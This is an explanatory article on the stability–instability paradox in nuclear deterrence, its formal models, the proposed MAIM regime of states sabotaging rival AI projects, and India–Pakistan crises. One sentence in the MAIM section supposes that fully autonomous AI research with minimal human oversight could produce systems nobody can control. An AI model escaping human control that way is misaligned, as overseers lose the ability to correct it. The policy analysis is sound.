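# The stability–instability paradox and mutual threats against AI projects

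## Nuclear deterrence, escalation ladders and threats to sabotage AI projects

The stability–instability paradox is the claim that when two rivals can each destroy the other with nuclear weapons and neither can prevent it, all-out war between them becomes less likely and lesser conflict becomes more likely. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War, and analysts have since applied it to India and Pakistan, NATO and Russia, and the United States and China. It may also apply to artificial intelligence. In March 2025, "Superintelligence Strategy" argued that powerful states will threaten to sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects, and that these threats could keep a kind of peace, as many strategists believe nuclear weapons have done.

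### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on strategies of denial, uses this standard definition by the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke. In 1961, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter. A country that fears its neighbour will seize a border province can threaten to bomb the neighbour's capital if that happens, which is deterrence by punishment. Or it can fill the province with troops and fortifications until an invasion looks hopeless, which is deterrence by denial. Many defence policies mix the two, and the choice of forces often shows which one a government has in mind. According to RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran*, the ability to reinforce a threatened region quickly signals denial,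 while moving extra strike forces into it signals punishment.

Threats of punishment are usually harder to make believable than threats of denial. Troops in a fortified province will fight because someone is attacking them. A government that has threatened to bomb its neighbour's capital must decide whether to do so after the province has fallen, when bombing may win nothing back and may bring bombs in return. The neighbour knows this, so the threat has to be believable as well as terrible. Nuclear weapons made this problem acute because no defence could be relied on to stop every bomber or missile, which left governments relying mainly on punishment.

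### Second strike and mutual assured destruction

In 1953 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it and reach their targets. He thought the many Western politicians and commentators who took it for granted that neither country would attack the other were mistaken.

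His best illustration was a claim by the journalist Richard Rovere that aggression would be folly for the Soviet Union even if it had ten thousand warheads and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere had assumed that the bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were on ten separate bases, each in a shelter that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, the chance of one of them surviving the attack aimed at it was about one in a million. He wrote that a deterrent needs "a capability to strike second". He said such a force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy a target that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The missile submarine, which the United States introduced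 from 1959, became the standard example of a second-strike weapon because an attacker would struggle to find and destroy it.

When both rivals have a second strike, they are mutually vulnerable. If the Soviet Union had destroyed every American airfield and missile silo in a single morning in the 1970s, American submarines could still have destroyed Soviet cities that afternoon, and Soviet submarines could have done the same after an American attack. Neither government could gain by going first. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, adds that neither had to go first out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling had worried in the late 1950s that the main incentive to launch a total war might be the dread of "being a poor second for not going first", an incentive that mutual vulnerability removes.

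The extreme form of this condition is mutual assured destruction. Donald Brennan, a strategist who thought it irrational to rely on weapons that could destroy society, coined the phrase for its acronym, MAD. If safety rests on each side's ability to ruin the other, then defences are dangerous, a conclusion that strikes most newcomers as perverse. Kurita recounts that arms control thinkers came to see inaccurate long-range missiles, fit only for hitting cities, as stabilising. They saw missile defences and weapons suited to destroying the other side's missiles as destabilising.

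### The escalation ladder

Most hostile acts are far less severe than nuclear war. Strategists rank hostile acts by severity on an escalation ladder, where each step is a rung. Books by Herman Kahn (1965) and Bernard Brodie (1966) made the language of escalation popular. In a border dispute, the ladder might start with patrols harassing each other, then move up through artillery fire, an air strike on a military base, a full invasion, and a nuclear weapon used against troops. The top rung would be the destruction of cities on both sides. Because there are rungs in between, a government can answer an air strike with an air strike, or go one rung higher to show resolve, without jumping to the top.

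Real conflict is less orderly than an escalation ladder. Rivals may disagree about the order of the rungs, and one may see as a warning what the other sees as an assault. They may also escalate without meaning to, and some strategists have seen a use in that danger. Schelling imagined two adversaries in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn the room down, because both would die, but either can engage in brinkmanship by making a fire more likely and hoping that the other backs off first. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a commentary of September 2026, thinks the gasoline room fits the present AI rivalry better than Oppenheimer's scorpions in a bottle, because scorpions that meet repeatedly can settle into a stable standoff and he sees nothing stable about AI.

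### The stability–instability paradox

Writers on the paradox most often cite Glenn Snyder's 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. Snyder held that the more stable the nuclear balance becomes, the less stable the overall balance becomes at lower levels of violence. If neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it, each will feel less inhibited about starting a conventional war, and even about making limited use of a few nuclear weapons. He had Cold War Europe in mind, where NATO relied on American nuclear threats to offset the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces. Writers have since applied the claim far beyond that setting, and not always carefully. Kurita complains that scholars use the term widely without agreeing on what the paradox causes or how. In a foreword published in 2013, Schelling asked whether strategic stability is always,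 usually or seldom a good thing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The AI proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. It describes a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI with preventive sabotage.

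Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gave the fullest explanation of why states would go so far. Their first reason is military. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, possibly including advanced missile defences, new kinds of drones and massively destructive cyberweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the lead in making the next weapon more important than any single weapon. Such a state might even escape from mutual vulnerability, because it could strike its rivals without fearing retaliation. They argue that promises of good behaviour would not help much, since Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

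Hendrycks and Khoja's argument focuses on what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Researchers working with AI tools, as they do today, would not qualify. An intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Critics had pointed out that China and the United States seem to be only months apart, which makes a decisive advantage hard to imagine. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months might be enough for a state that had automated its research and could expand it at machine speed. They also argue that rivals would have a reason to interfere regardless of anyone's intentions, because with minimal human oversight, nobody may be able to control what the recursion produces. In that case, even the state's allies would have grounds for alarm.

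Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the means to sabotage rival AI projects as well as the motive. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax by the standards of a well-resourced intelligence service, and a powerful state could block the fragile supply chain for the best chips for months or years. A developer could harden its project against all this, but the work would be slow and very expensive, and the developer would lose ground to its rivals. Governments could start without a dramatic decision because, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are part of what intelligence and cyber agencies do even when the stakes are low.

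*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible responses to a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which a state uses to find out how far its rival has got. Next is covert sabotage, which degrades a project and may leave its owners unsure whether they have suffered an attack or a fault. Above that are overt cyberattacks, followed by kinetic (physical) attacks on data centres. At the top are broader hostilities, in which the conflict spreads beyond AI and the states may start to climb their existing escalation ladders, including the nuclear one. The paper uses the term "maiming attacks" for attacks on a rival's AI project, from covert tampering to missile strikes.

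They present all this as a description as well as a recommendation, arguing that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position because sabotage is relatively easy. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* is more cautious and claims only that states may soon enter such a dynamic, which will become the default regime as they wake up to the possibility. The cautious version is easier to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja grant that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to shift as officials grasp the implications. Deterrence depends on what the other side expects, so the vulnerability of data centres is not enough if the people who run them do not yet expect an attack. The case that MAIM already exists is therefore strong on states' ability to sabotage each other's projects but much weaker on their intention to do so.

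### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The similar names of MAIM and MAD suggest a comparison, which several critics took literally. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that MAIM could match MAD in the reliability of retaliation or in attribution (identifying who carried out an attack). Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the parallel was only a teaching device. Under MAD, a state that is attacked destroys its attacker in return, whereas MAIM works by preemption. A state disrupts a rival's project when it comes to see that project as an imminent threat, even if it has not been attacked. They prefer to compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

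If that is right, the threat of sabotage has different requirements from nuclear deterrence. It does not require a second-strike capability in Wohlstetter's sense, because the sabotage comes before the blow it is supposed to prevent. On this account, it does not require attribution either. A nuclear power must know whom to punish, but a developer that expects repeated sabotage has a reason to stop even if nobody ever identifies the saboteur.

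In the terms of deterrence theory, the lower rungs of MAIM look more like denial than punishment, because the racing state loses what it was trying to get and possibly nothing else. Punishment properly begins only near the top of the ladder, where hostilities extend beyond AI. The argument about attribution is sound, but it applies only to the developer's decision to start. A state whose project has just failed will still want to know who was responsible, and what it believes will affect what it does next.

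The two schemes also have different goals. MAD has to prevent nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. To keep MAIM stable until then, they recommend agreed thresholds, inspections and restraint in hardening data centres. Whether AI rivals could have anything like a stable top rung on their escalation ladder is still in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) cites both the proposal and its critics.

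Another difference is that any use of the deterrent weapons under MAD means deterrence has failed, whereas MAIM has no such clear line. If a rival races ahead, Hendrycks and Khoja want other states to apply "escalating interventions" that convey growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. They add that where talks have failed to settle what is unacceptable, an early escalation can itself signal that the rival has crossed a line. Small attacks are thus one of the regime's ordinary means of communication. They may be rare and well understood, and stop once the rival has understood the message. But as the paradox suggests, a state that feels sure its rival will not escalate all the way over one sabotaged training run may also find reasons to sabotage the next. It is therefore unclear whether such a standoff would be quiet or full of small attacks.

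## How a stable top rung can encourage conflict on lower rungs

### The argument in Cold War Europe

The paradox grew out of NATO's reliance on nuclear threats to make up for its weaker conventional forces. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, explains that a general war in Europe would almost certainly have forced the United States to turn to nuclear weapons. While the Soviet Union had no reliable way to hit American cities, the United States could threaten to use these weapons with little risk to its own cities. Once the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability, a president who carried out the threat would have been giving up New York to save Hamburg, and Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that any president would do so.

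The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart saw what might follow as early as 1956, according to Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a draft paper that models the paradox mathematically. They add that Snyder's 1965 essay contains the logic but not the name. The argument has four steps:

1. Each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither can gain by launching one.
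2. Each side knows this about the other, so neither expects the other to launch one on purpose, even to avoid losing a smaller war.
3. A government that sends tanks across a border, or arms a proxy, therefore has little reason to fear a nuclear reply.
4. The outcome then depends on local strength, and whichever side is stronger locally has more reason to use it.

The political scientist Robert Jervis discussed the argument in a 1979 article and in books published in 1984 and 1989, and summarized it in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). If the threat of all-out retaliation is believable only as a response to all-out attack, then nuclear weapons can at best prevent nuclear war, and they may even make lesser violence easier. Some observers explained Soviet behaviour in Africa this way, arguing that Moscow was using the nuclear stalemate as a shield that let it send military aid,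 surrogate troops and even its own forces into areas it had never controlled. Jervis also noted that two nuclear powers, the Soviet Union and China, had skirmished on their common border. However, he thought the stalemate gave less protection than this suggests, for reasons that concern the third step.

Western strategists proposed two remedies. One was to add ways of fighting below all-out nuclear war, so that NATO could answer a limited attack with a limited response. The Kennedy administration adopted such a policy, called "flexible response". The other was "coupling", which meant tying a conventional war in Europe so closely to a nuclear one that Soviet leaders could not count on keeping the war conventional. Kroenig and Trager remark that advocates of coupling were in effect asking to destabilise the nuclear balance, though they avoided the word "destabilise". An essay in War on the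 Rocks calls the underlying idea "optimum instability", meaning that a little danger at the top rung may help keep the peace if perfect safety there would invite war on lower rungs.

### A rule for the challenger

A simple rule shows what the argument needs in order to work. Suppose that a state, the challenger, is considering an attack at a low rung. Let *g* be what it expects to gain, *c* the cost of its rival's limited response, *p* the chance that the conflict reaches the top rung, and *L* the loss it would suffer there. The challenger attacks if

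*g* > *c* + *pL*

If the challenger would gain 5 units and lose 2 from the response, its net gain without escalation is 3. It can therefore tolerate any probability of escalation *p* below 3/*L*, where *L* is the loss at the top rung. It will accept a risk of up to 3% if that loss is 100, 0.3% if it is 1,000, and 0.03% if it is 10,000.

So making the top rung more destructive, with nothing else changed, discourages small attacks, which is the opposite of the paradox. With *g* and *c* fixed, the paradox holds only if *p* falls by a larger factor than *L* rises. Suppose that *L* starts at 100 and *p* at 2%. The expected cost of attacking is 2 + 2 = 4, and the challenger attacks. Both sides then build much larger arsenals, and *L* rises a hundredfold to 10,000. If *p* falls twentyfold to 0.1%, the expected cost rises to 2 + 10 = 12 and the challenger does not attack. If *p* falls 200-fold to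 0.01%, the expected cost is only 2 + 1 = 3, and attacking is more attractive than it was before the build-up.

Kroenig and Trager offer a reason to think that secure arsenals might reduce *p* that sharply. In their model, two states each decide whether to start a conventional war. If either does, both then decide simultaneously whether to launch a nuclear attack. Suppose that State 1 could destroy most of State 2's weapons by striking first. State 1 will be tempted to do so once fighting begins, and State 2, knowing this, would rather launch its weapons than lose them. State 1 knows this too, which gives it another reason to strike early. Both can see that any conventional war would turn nuclear within moments, so neither starts one. If both states have a second-strike capability, however, neither has a motive to launch first, and a dissatisfied state can fight a conventional war without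 setting off a nuclear exchange.

In Kroenig and Trager's model, once the dissatisfied state's temptation to strike first is low enough, lowering it further does not change the chance of conventional war. The model also has a second equilibrium, in which both states expect any challenge to bring nuclear war, so neither makes one. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have had many small conflicts. That is a fair reason, but it means their conclusion depends partly on the historical record and not on the model's logic alone.

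The same rule separates NATO's two remedies. Flexible response raised *c*, and coupling raised *p*. Jervis's 1979 article *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* broadly defended assured destruction, the position that the United States needs little more than to be certain it can destroy enemy cities after absorbing a first strike. Opponents said that the threat was not credible and that the result would be catastrophic if deterrence failed. Supporters replied that flexible response was costly, ineffective and dangerous, and that fear of devastation already made deterrence fairly easy.

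Under the rule, whether a state attacks also depends heavily on *g*, which discussions of the paradox often neglect. A safe top rung removes an obstacle to attacking, but a state with nothing to gain will not attack however safe it feels. Jervis agreed with the political scientist John Mueller that the Soviet Union was basically a satisfied power. If they were right, Soviet restraint in Europe is poor evidence against the paradox, because the temptation may never have been large enough to test it. Jervis added that satisfied states have still gone to war, since a state can often make itself more secure only by making another less secure.

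### Two versions of the paradox

Writers often use the paradox to mean one of two things. In what may be called the confidence version, both sides fight freely because they trust that a limited fight will stay limited (*p* is small). In the fear version, the victim of an attack holds back because it worries that any serious reply might lead to nuclear war, so the challenger can probe with little harm to itself (*c* is small).

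The difference is easier to see if the victim's decision appears in the rule. Let *r* be the chance that the victim responds, *k* the cost that its response would impose on the challenger, and *q* the chance that the response leads on to the top rung. If an attack that goes unanswered carries no danger of its own, the challenger attacks if

*g* > *r*(*k* + *qL*)

In the confidence version, the gain is still 5, the loss from a response is 2 and the loss at the top rung is 10,000. The victim is certain to respond, but the chance that its response leads to nuclear war is tiny, say 0.01%. The challenger's expected loss is 2 + (0.01% × 10,000) = 3, which is less than the gain, so it attacks even though it expects a fight.

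In the fear version, the chance that a response leads to the top rung is much higher, say 0.4%. If the victim were certain to respond, the challenger would expect to lose 2 + 40 = 42, far more than it could gain. But the victim would also expect to lose about that much by responding, perhaps over a few square miles of mountainside. If the challenger thinks the victim is only 10% likely to respond, its expected loss falls to 4.2 and it attacks. At 20%, the expected loss is 8.4 and it does not attack. The fear version therefore works only if the challenger can rely on the victim's restraint.

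The two versions predict different behaviour by the victim. In the confidence version, the victim retaliates in kind because it is no more afraid of escalation than the challenger is. Either side may start the next round, and the one with the stronger local forces will tend to win. In the fear version, the victim absorbs the attack or responds much less forcefully, and the same dissatisfied state does most of the attacking. Military strength matters less in this version than each side's willingness to run risks. Kapur (2005) argues in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that the standard paradox would not predict India's refusal to retaliate in kind against attacks by Pakistan or its proxies.

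The two versions also lead to opposite advice. If the confidence version is right, a government that makes nuclear escalation less likely should expect more small wars, but if the fear version is right, the same measures could reduce them, because a victim that no longer fears escalation is free to hit back. Writers who cite "the paradox" for or against an arms control measure therefore have to say which version applies, and many do not.

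Fear of the same catastrophe should restrain both sides, so the fear version has to explain why it restrains the victim more. Part of the reason is that the challenger takes a hill and stops, leaving the victim to decide whether to start the larger fight. The value of the hill also matters, as the political scientist Peter Schram shows in a formal model. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), a defender first chooses how strong to make its conventional forces. A challenger then decides whether to try to seize some asset, and the defender decides whether to give way or fight. Neither would deliberately launch nuclear weapons over this asset, but every day of fighting carries some chance of an accidental nuclear exchange.

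To deter the challenger, the defender must be strong enough that the challenger expects fighting to leave it worse off, and strong enough to be willing to fight itself. Nuclear risk makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. Let *w* be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *v* the value each side puts on the asset, and *K* the running cost of fighting, including the danger of a nuclear accident. When the two sides are alike and the model's constant for how quickly conventional fighting ends is set to 1, the challenger stays away if *w* is at least *v*/*K*, and the defender will fight if *w* is at least 1 − *v*/*K*.

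Suppose that the danger of a nuclear accident raises *K* from 20 to 25. If the asset is worth 15 to each side, the first condition is harder to meet, and the danger makes deterrence easier by lowering the chance of winning that the defender needs from 75% to 60%. If the asset is worth only 5, the second condition is harder to meet, and the chance the defender needs rises from 75% to 80%. The challenger then benefits from the danger, because it expects the defender to give way over something minor. Schram suggests that West Germany, which both superpowers valued highly, was an example of the first case, and that many Cold War crises in Latin America, Africa and Asia were examples of the second. This would fit the complaint about Soviet conduct in Africa, where the West had less at stake. It also suggests that the fear version applies mostly to small prizes.

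### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

The third step of the original argument assumed that a nuclear war can begin only if someone decides to start one. Schelling denied this, as his image of the gasoline-filled room suggests, and he called the tactic available to the people in it "the threat that leaves something to chance." The game theorist Robert Powell applies this idea to mutual assured destruction in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book on deterrence. He argues that a state that would never launch a massive attack on purpose may still be able to use its arsenal to coerce others by raising the risk of one.

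*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) counts accidents and the limits of leaders' self-control among the sources of this risk. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error. Jervis quotes Kennedy's response: "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." Kennedy feared a mistake further down the chain of command more than he feared the intentions of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

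If escalation works like this, limited war can also serve to raise the risk of a larger war. Schelling wrote in 1966, in a passage Schram quotes, that this is a main consequence of limited war and potentially a main purpose of fighting one. A small NATO force in Germany could therefore deter an invasion it had no hope of stopping, provided the fighting would create enough risk of a larger war. The argument reached the White House early. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a roundtable on Jervis's 1989 book, recounts that Kennedy's reading over one weekend of the 1961 Berlin crisis included a memo by Schelling on nuclear strategy in Berlin.

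In Schelling's account, states compete by running risks and the more determined one wins, so ordinary military strength matters little. Powell (2012), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*, a lecture at Columbia University, objected that this account omits a trade-off leaders face in real crises. Committing more force improves a state's chance of winning if events stay under control, but also makes it more likely that events will get out of control.

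In Powell's model, the challenger chooses how much force to use, and the defender can give way or push the risk higher. Suppose the challenger would gain 5 by winning and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Sending another division would raise its chance of success from 50% to 60%, which is worth 0.5. If the division also adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, the expected loss is also 0.5, and the challenger has no reason to send it. The challenger decides this way when both sides know it is more determined. When both know the defender is more determined, the challenger uses less force, keeping the crisis calm enough that the defender cannot win by raising the risk. Contests in brinkmanship occur only when the two sides are unsure which of them is more determined, and the challenger may then use a great deal of force and run a high risk of catastrophe.

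The published version of the model, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), includes a formal statement of the paradox that seems at first to contradict Snyder's. Snyder held that a more stable nuclear balance brings more conflict below it. Powell finds that a *less* stable balance makes conflict at high levels of violence less likely and conflict at lower levels more likely. By a less stable balance he means a sharper trade-off, in which each addition of force adds more risk. A challenger in that position has good reason to send a few hundred irregulars rather than its armoured divisions. If the trade-off is gentle, it can accept the risk of sending the divisions. The two claims are compatible if Snyder's concerns large conventional wars and Powell's concerns how violent a challenger chooses to be. But they make opposite predictions about small attacks, and much of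 the confusion about the paradox comes from using "lower levels" for both an invasion and a raid.

Kroenig and Trager acknowledge a similar reversal. Their result depends on states choosing nuclear war. In models where nuclear war happens by chance, and becomes more likely as a conventional war grows more severe, greater nuclear danger can produce more conventional conflict. As in the fear version, a strong state hesitates to press its advantage, and its hesitation encourages a weak one. Kroenig and Trager regard these cases as exceptions, but such cases could be common if nuclear wars start the way Schelling thought they might.

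More force may not mean more risk. Schram argues that the risk depends heavily on how long the fighting lasts, since time allows for faulty warnings, overambitious commanders and attacks on communications that an enemy may mistake for the start of something worse. In his model, evenly matched armies fight longest, so overwhelming force can be the safer choice. Conventional fighting ends at a rate proportional to 1/(*w*(1 − *w*)), where *w* is again the defender's chance of winning. If the constant is 1 and the rate of nuclear accidents is 0.1, an even contest has about a 2.4% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with about 0.9% for a contest that the defender is 90% likely to win.

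Schram's main example is Hungary in 1956. Soviet leaders believed that the uprising there might lead to a confrontation with the West, but still sent some 30,000 troops, who crushed it in about eight days. In his reading, they used so much force partly because a long conflict would have been more dangerous. The United States did not intervene, so the case cannot show how risky a direct clash would have been, but it is a reason not to assume that fear of escalation always produces restraint. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a more recent article on coercion in nuclear crises, takes a middle position. It gives two conditions for a successful conventional threat, one of which is that the challenger has an option that can work militarily without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid, and sometimes no such option exists.

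### Can the top rung be both remote and frightening?

A logical objection to the paradox is that its two claims look inconsistent. It says that fear of nuclear war prevents large wars, but also that states fight small ones because nuclear war is safely out of reach. If *p* is zero, then *pL* is zero however large *L* is, and nothing prevents a small war from growing into a large one. If *p* is above zero and *L* is enormous, *pL* should deter small attacks too. So it seems that the top rung can't deter large wars without also deterring small ones.

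Nuclear weapons do not deter all conflict between nuclear powers, since the Soviet Union and China fought each other on a small scale when both had them. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons had a strongly pacifying effect, came close to saying the opposite. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he argued that nuclear weapons cancel out conventional superiority, because a state that escalates with conventional forces risks a nuclear strike. On this view, large armies are no better than small ones, since nobody can use them against a nuclear power.

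The best reply to the objection is that *p* depends on the rung. Suppose again that the loss at the top is 10,000. A raid offers a gain of 5, with a direct loss of 2 and a 0.01% chance of leading to nuclear war. Its expected loss is 3, so the challenger goes ahead. An invasion offers a gain of 50, with a direct loss of 20 and a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war. Its expected loss is 120, so the challenger does not invade. The same top rung can therefore deter an invasion while permitting a raid.

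This reply preserves the paradox but narrows it. A stable nuclear balance frees states to fight only up to the point where the risk of nuclear war begins to climb steeply. Raids, border skirmishes and fighting through proxies can stay below that point, but an invasion of West Germany would have been far beyond it, so the argument may be weakest in the setting for which Snyder devised it. Jervis similarly wrote that because any serious fighting might escalate, a state cannot safely use a local military advantage to push its rival out of a place the rival cares about deeply.

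It also matters whether rivals can control what happens after the first shots. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats the stability–instability paradox and brinkmanship as two of four models, each suited to different crises. It argues that these differences explain why studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons affect how crises turn out. This seems more sensible than looking for one model that fits every crisis, but a government in the middle of a crisis still has to work out which kind it is in.

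A challenger can get this wrong, because it bases its decision on the *p* it believes in rather than the true one. Jervis cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke's finding that, in nearly every case they studied, the state that challenged deterrence believed it could calculate the risks and control the unacceptable ones. That belief alone was not enough to cause a challenge, but a state that held it wrongly had lost one of its main reasons for caution.

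## India and Pakistan since 1998

Scholars now apply the paradox most often to India and Pakistan. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later they were fighting in the mountains of Kashmir. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count the clash of May 2025 as the two countries' sixth militarised crisis since the tests. No crisis has ended in a nuclear explosion or a full-scale invasion, as the paradox would predict. But India's responses to attack have become more forceful since 2008, and specialists disagree about whether nuclear weapons encouraged the violence, limited it, or did both.

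Most of the crises concern Kashmir, a mainly Muslim territory that both countries claim. A military boundary called the Line of Control divides it. India could accept that division, but Pakistan wants more of the territory and fought for it in 1947–48 and again in 1965. In 1971 India helped Pakistan's eastern half break away and become Bangladesh. After that defeat, Pakistan stopped challenging India over Kashmir for almost two decades. Around 1989 an insurgency began in the Indian-held part. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* traces it to decades of Indian misrule, including rigged elections and the arrest of elected officials. Pakistan then trained and armed many of the insurgents and helped them cross the line, though it admits only to moral and political support.

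### Kargil, 1999

In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers dressed as local militants crossed the Line of Control near the town of Kargil and occupied mountain positions up to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory. From there they could threaten the roads supplying Indian troops farther north, above all on the Siachen Glacier, which both countries claim. Kapur (2008) recounts in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* that India discovered the intruders in May 1999 and drove them out peak by peak with infantry, artillery and air strikes. India also moved warships into position to threaten a blockade of Karachi, Pakistan's main port. But its troops never crossed the Line of Control, although attacking across it elsewhere would have been easier than fighting uphill at 15,000 feet. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and signed an American-drafted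 agreement to restore the line. More than 1,000 soldiers had died, enough to meet the usual social science definition of a war.

Few people had expected fighting so soon after the tests. *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, quotes the political scientist Devin Hagerty, who wrote in 1998 that no law of international relations was more ironclad than that "nuclear weapon states do not fight wars with one another." An Indian government committee that reviewed the fighting said the tests had possibly not ruled out a major conventional war, "but only up to a given threshold", and that Pakistan had exploited the margin below it.

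India's reasons for staying on its own side of the line matter for the paradox. Kapur interviewed several of the people involved, including V.P. Malik, the army chief during the war, who said that the government mainly wanted foreign support and expected to win more of it by showing restraint. Both Malik and Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the prime minister, said that India would have been ready to cross the line if the battle had gone badly, but by early June it was going well. Malik did concede that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had led India to rule out a full-scale war.

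These men had a motive to play down their fear, since an Indian leader who admitted it would have invited another Kargil. Kapur replies that they could just as usefully have claimed that they never considered crossing the Line of Control, and that they openly admitted that nuclear weapons had deterred them from full-scale war. This admission makes it fairly certain that the weapons prevented an invasion of Pakistan, but it is harder to say whether they also kept Indian troops behind the Line of Control.

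### The standoff of 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament while it was in session, killing several security officers but no members. India blamed two militant groups that Pakistan had backed, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and sent 500,000 troops to the Line of Control and the international border. Pakistan mobilised too, and about a million soldiers faced each other. India demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men, close the militants' training camps and stop fighters from crossing into Kashmir. If Pakistan refused, India planned to strike the camps and seize territory in Pakistani Kashmir. In January Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, banned both groups and promised to stop terrorists from using Pakistani territory against Kashmir, and India held off attacking.

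The second peak came on 14 May 2002, when militants killed 32 people at an Indian army camp at Kaluchak, most of them women and children from soldiers' families. India now planned to send three armoured corps into the desert of southern Pakistan. V.K. Sood, a former vice-chief of the Indian army, told Kapur that India had the strength to cut Pakistan in two, but that Pakistan would have used nuclear weapons to prevent it. The plan therefore aimed to destroy Pakistani forces without taking enough land to threaten Pakistan's survival. Before India could attack, Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, got Musharraf to promise to end infiltration permanently.

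India began withdrawing its troops in October 2002 without having attacked. Its leaders told Kapur that the pressure had worked, but Pakistan never handed over the twenty men India had demanded, and infiltration had started to rise again by mid-2002. According to Indian government figures in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, militant incidents in Indian Kashmir fell by about 11% that year, from 4,522 to 4,038.

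Many Indian officers concluded that their army had been too slow. It had taken weeks to bring its main attack forces up from the interior, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and the United States time to intervene. The officers began work on a doctrine called Cold Start. Within 72 to 96 hours of an order, three to five division-sized groups would cross the border and seize a long strip of territory 20 to 80 kilometres deep, which India hoped would be too shallow to provoke a major nuclear strike. Pakistani officers told Kapur that such a plan would make them rely more on nuclear weapons. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range missile that it said could carry a nuclear warhead.

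### Mumbai, 2008

Kapur wrote in 2008 that another militant attack on the scale of the parliament assault might well lead India to launch a major military response. That November, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba landed in Mumbai by sea and killed 166 people over almost three days. India broke off peace talks and gave Pakistan evidence about the attackers, but it did not strike. Pakistan arrested several members of the group and acknowledged that the attackers had done part of their planning on its soil.

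Fear of nuclear war may explain some of this restraint, though the officials involved gave other reasons. Shivshankar Menon, India's foreign secretary at the time, later wrote that the government had decided it would gain more by not attacking. A strike would have turned the world's attention from the massacre to the danger of war, and India wanted other governments to press Pakistan.

Death tolls alone do not explain when India responds. India mobilised half a million troops after the parliament attack but none after the Mumbai train bombings of 2006, which killed far more people (about 180). Kapur suggests that an attack on the seat of government, or on soldiers' families, was a greater national affront than an attack on commuters. The 2008 Mumbai attack does not fit this explanation well, since the gunmen occupied some of the city's best-known buildings and the attack was televised worldwide.

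### Uri, Balakot and Operation Sindoor

India's policy changed in 2016. On 18 September, militants attacked an army base at Uri, near the Line of Control, and killed 19 soldiers. Eleven days later, India announced that its special forces had crossed the line at night and struck militants who were preparing to infiltrate. Indian troops had made small raids across the line before, but this time the government publicised the raid. Pakistan denied the raid and said that two of its soldiers had died in ordinary firing across the line. Having denied the raid, Pakistan did not need to retaliate for it, and the crisis faded.

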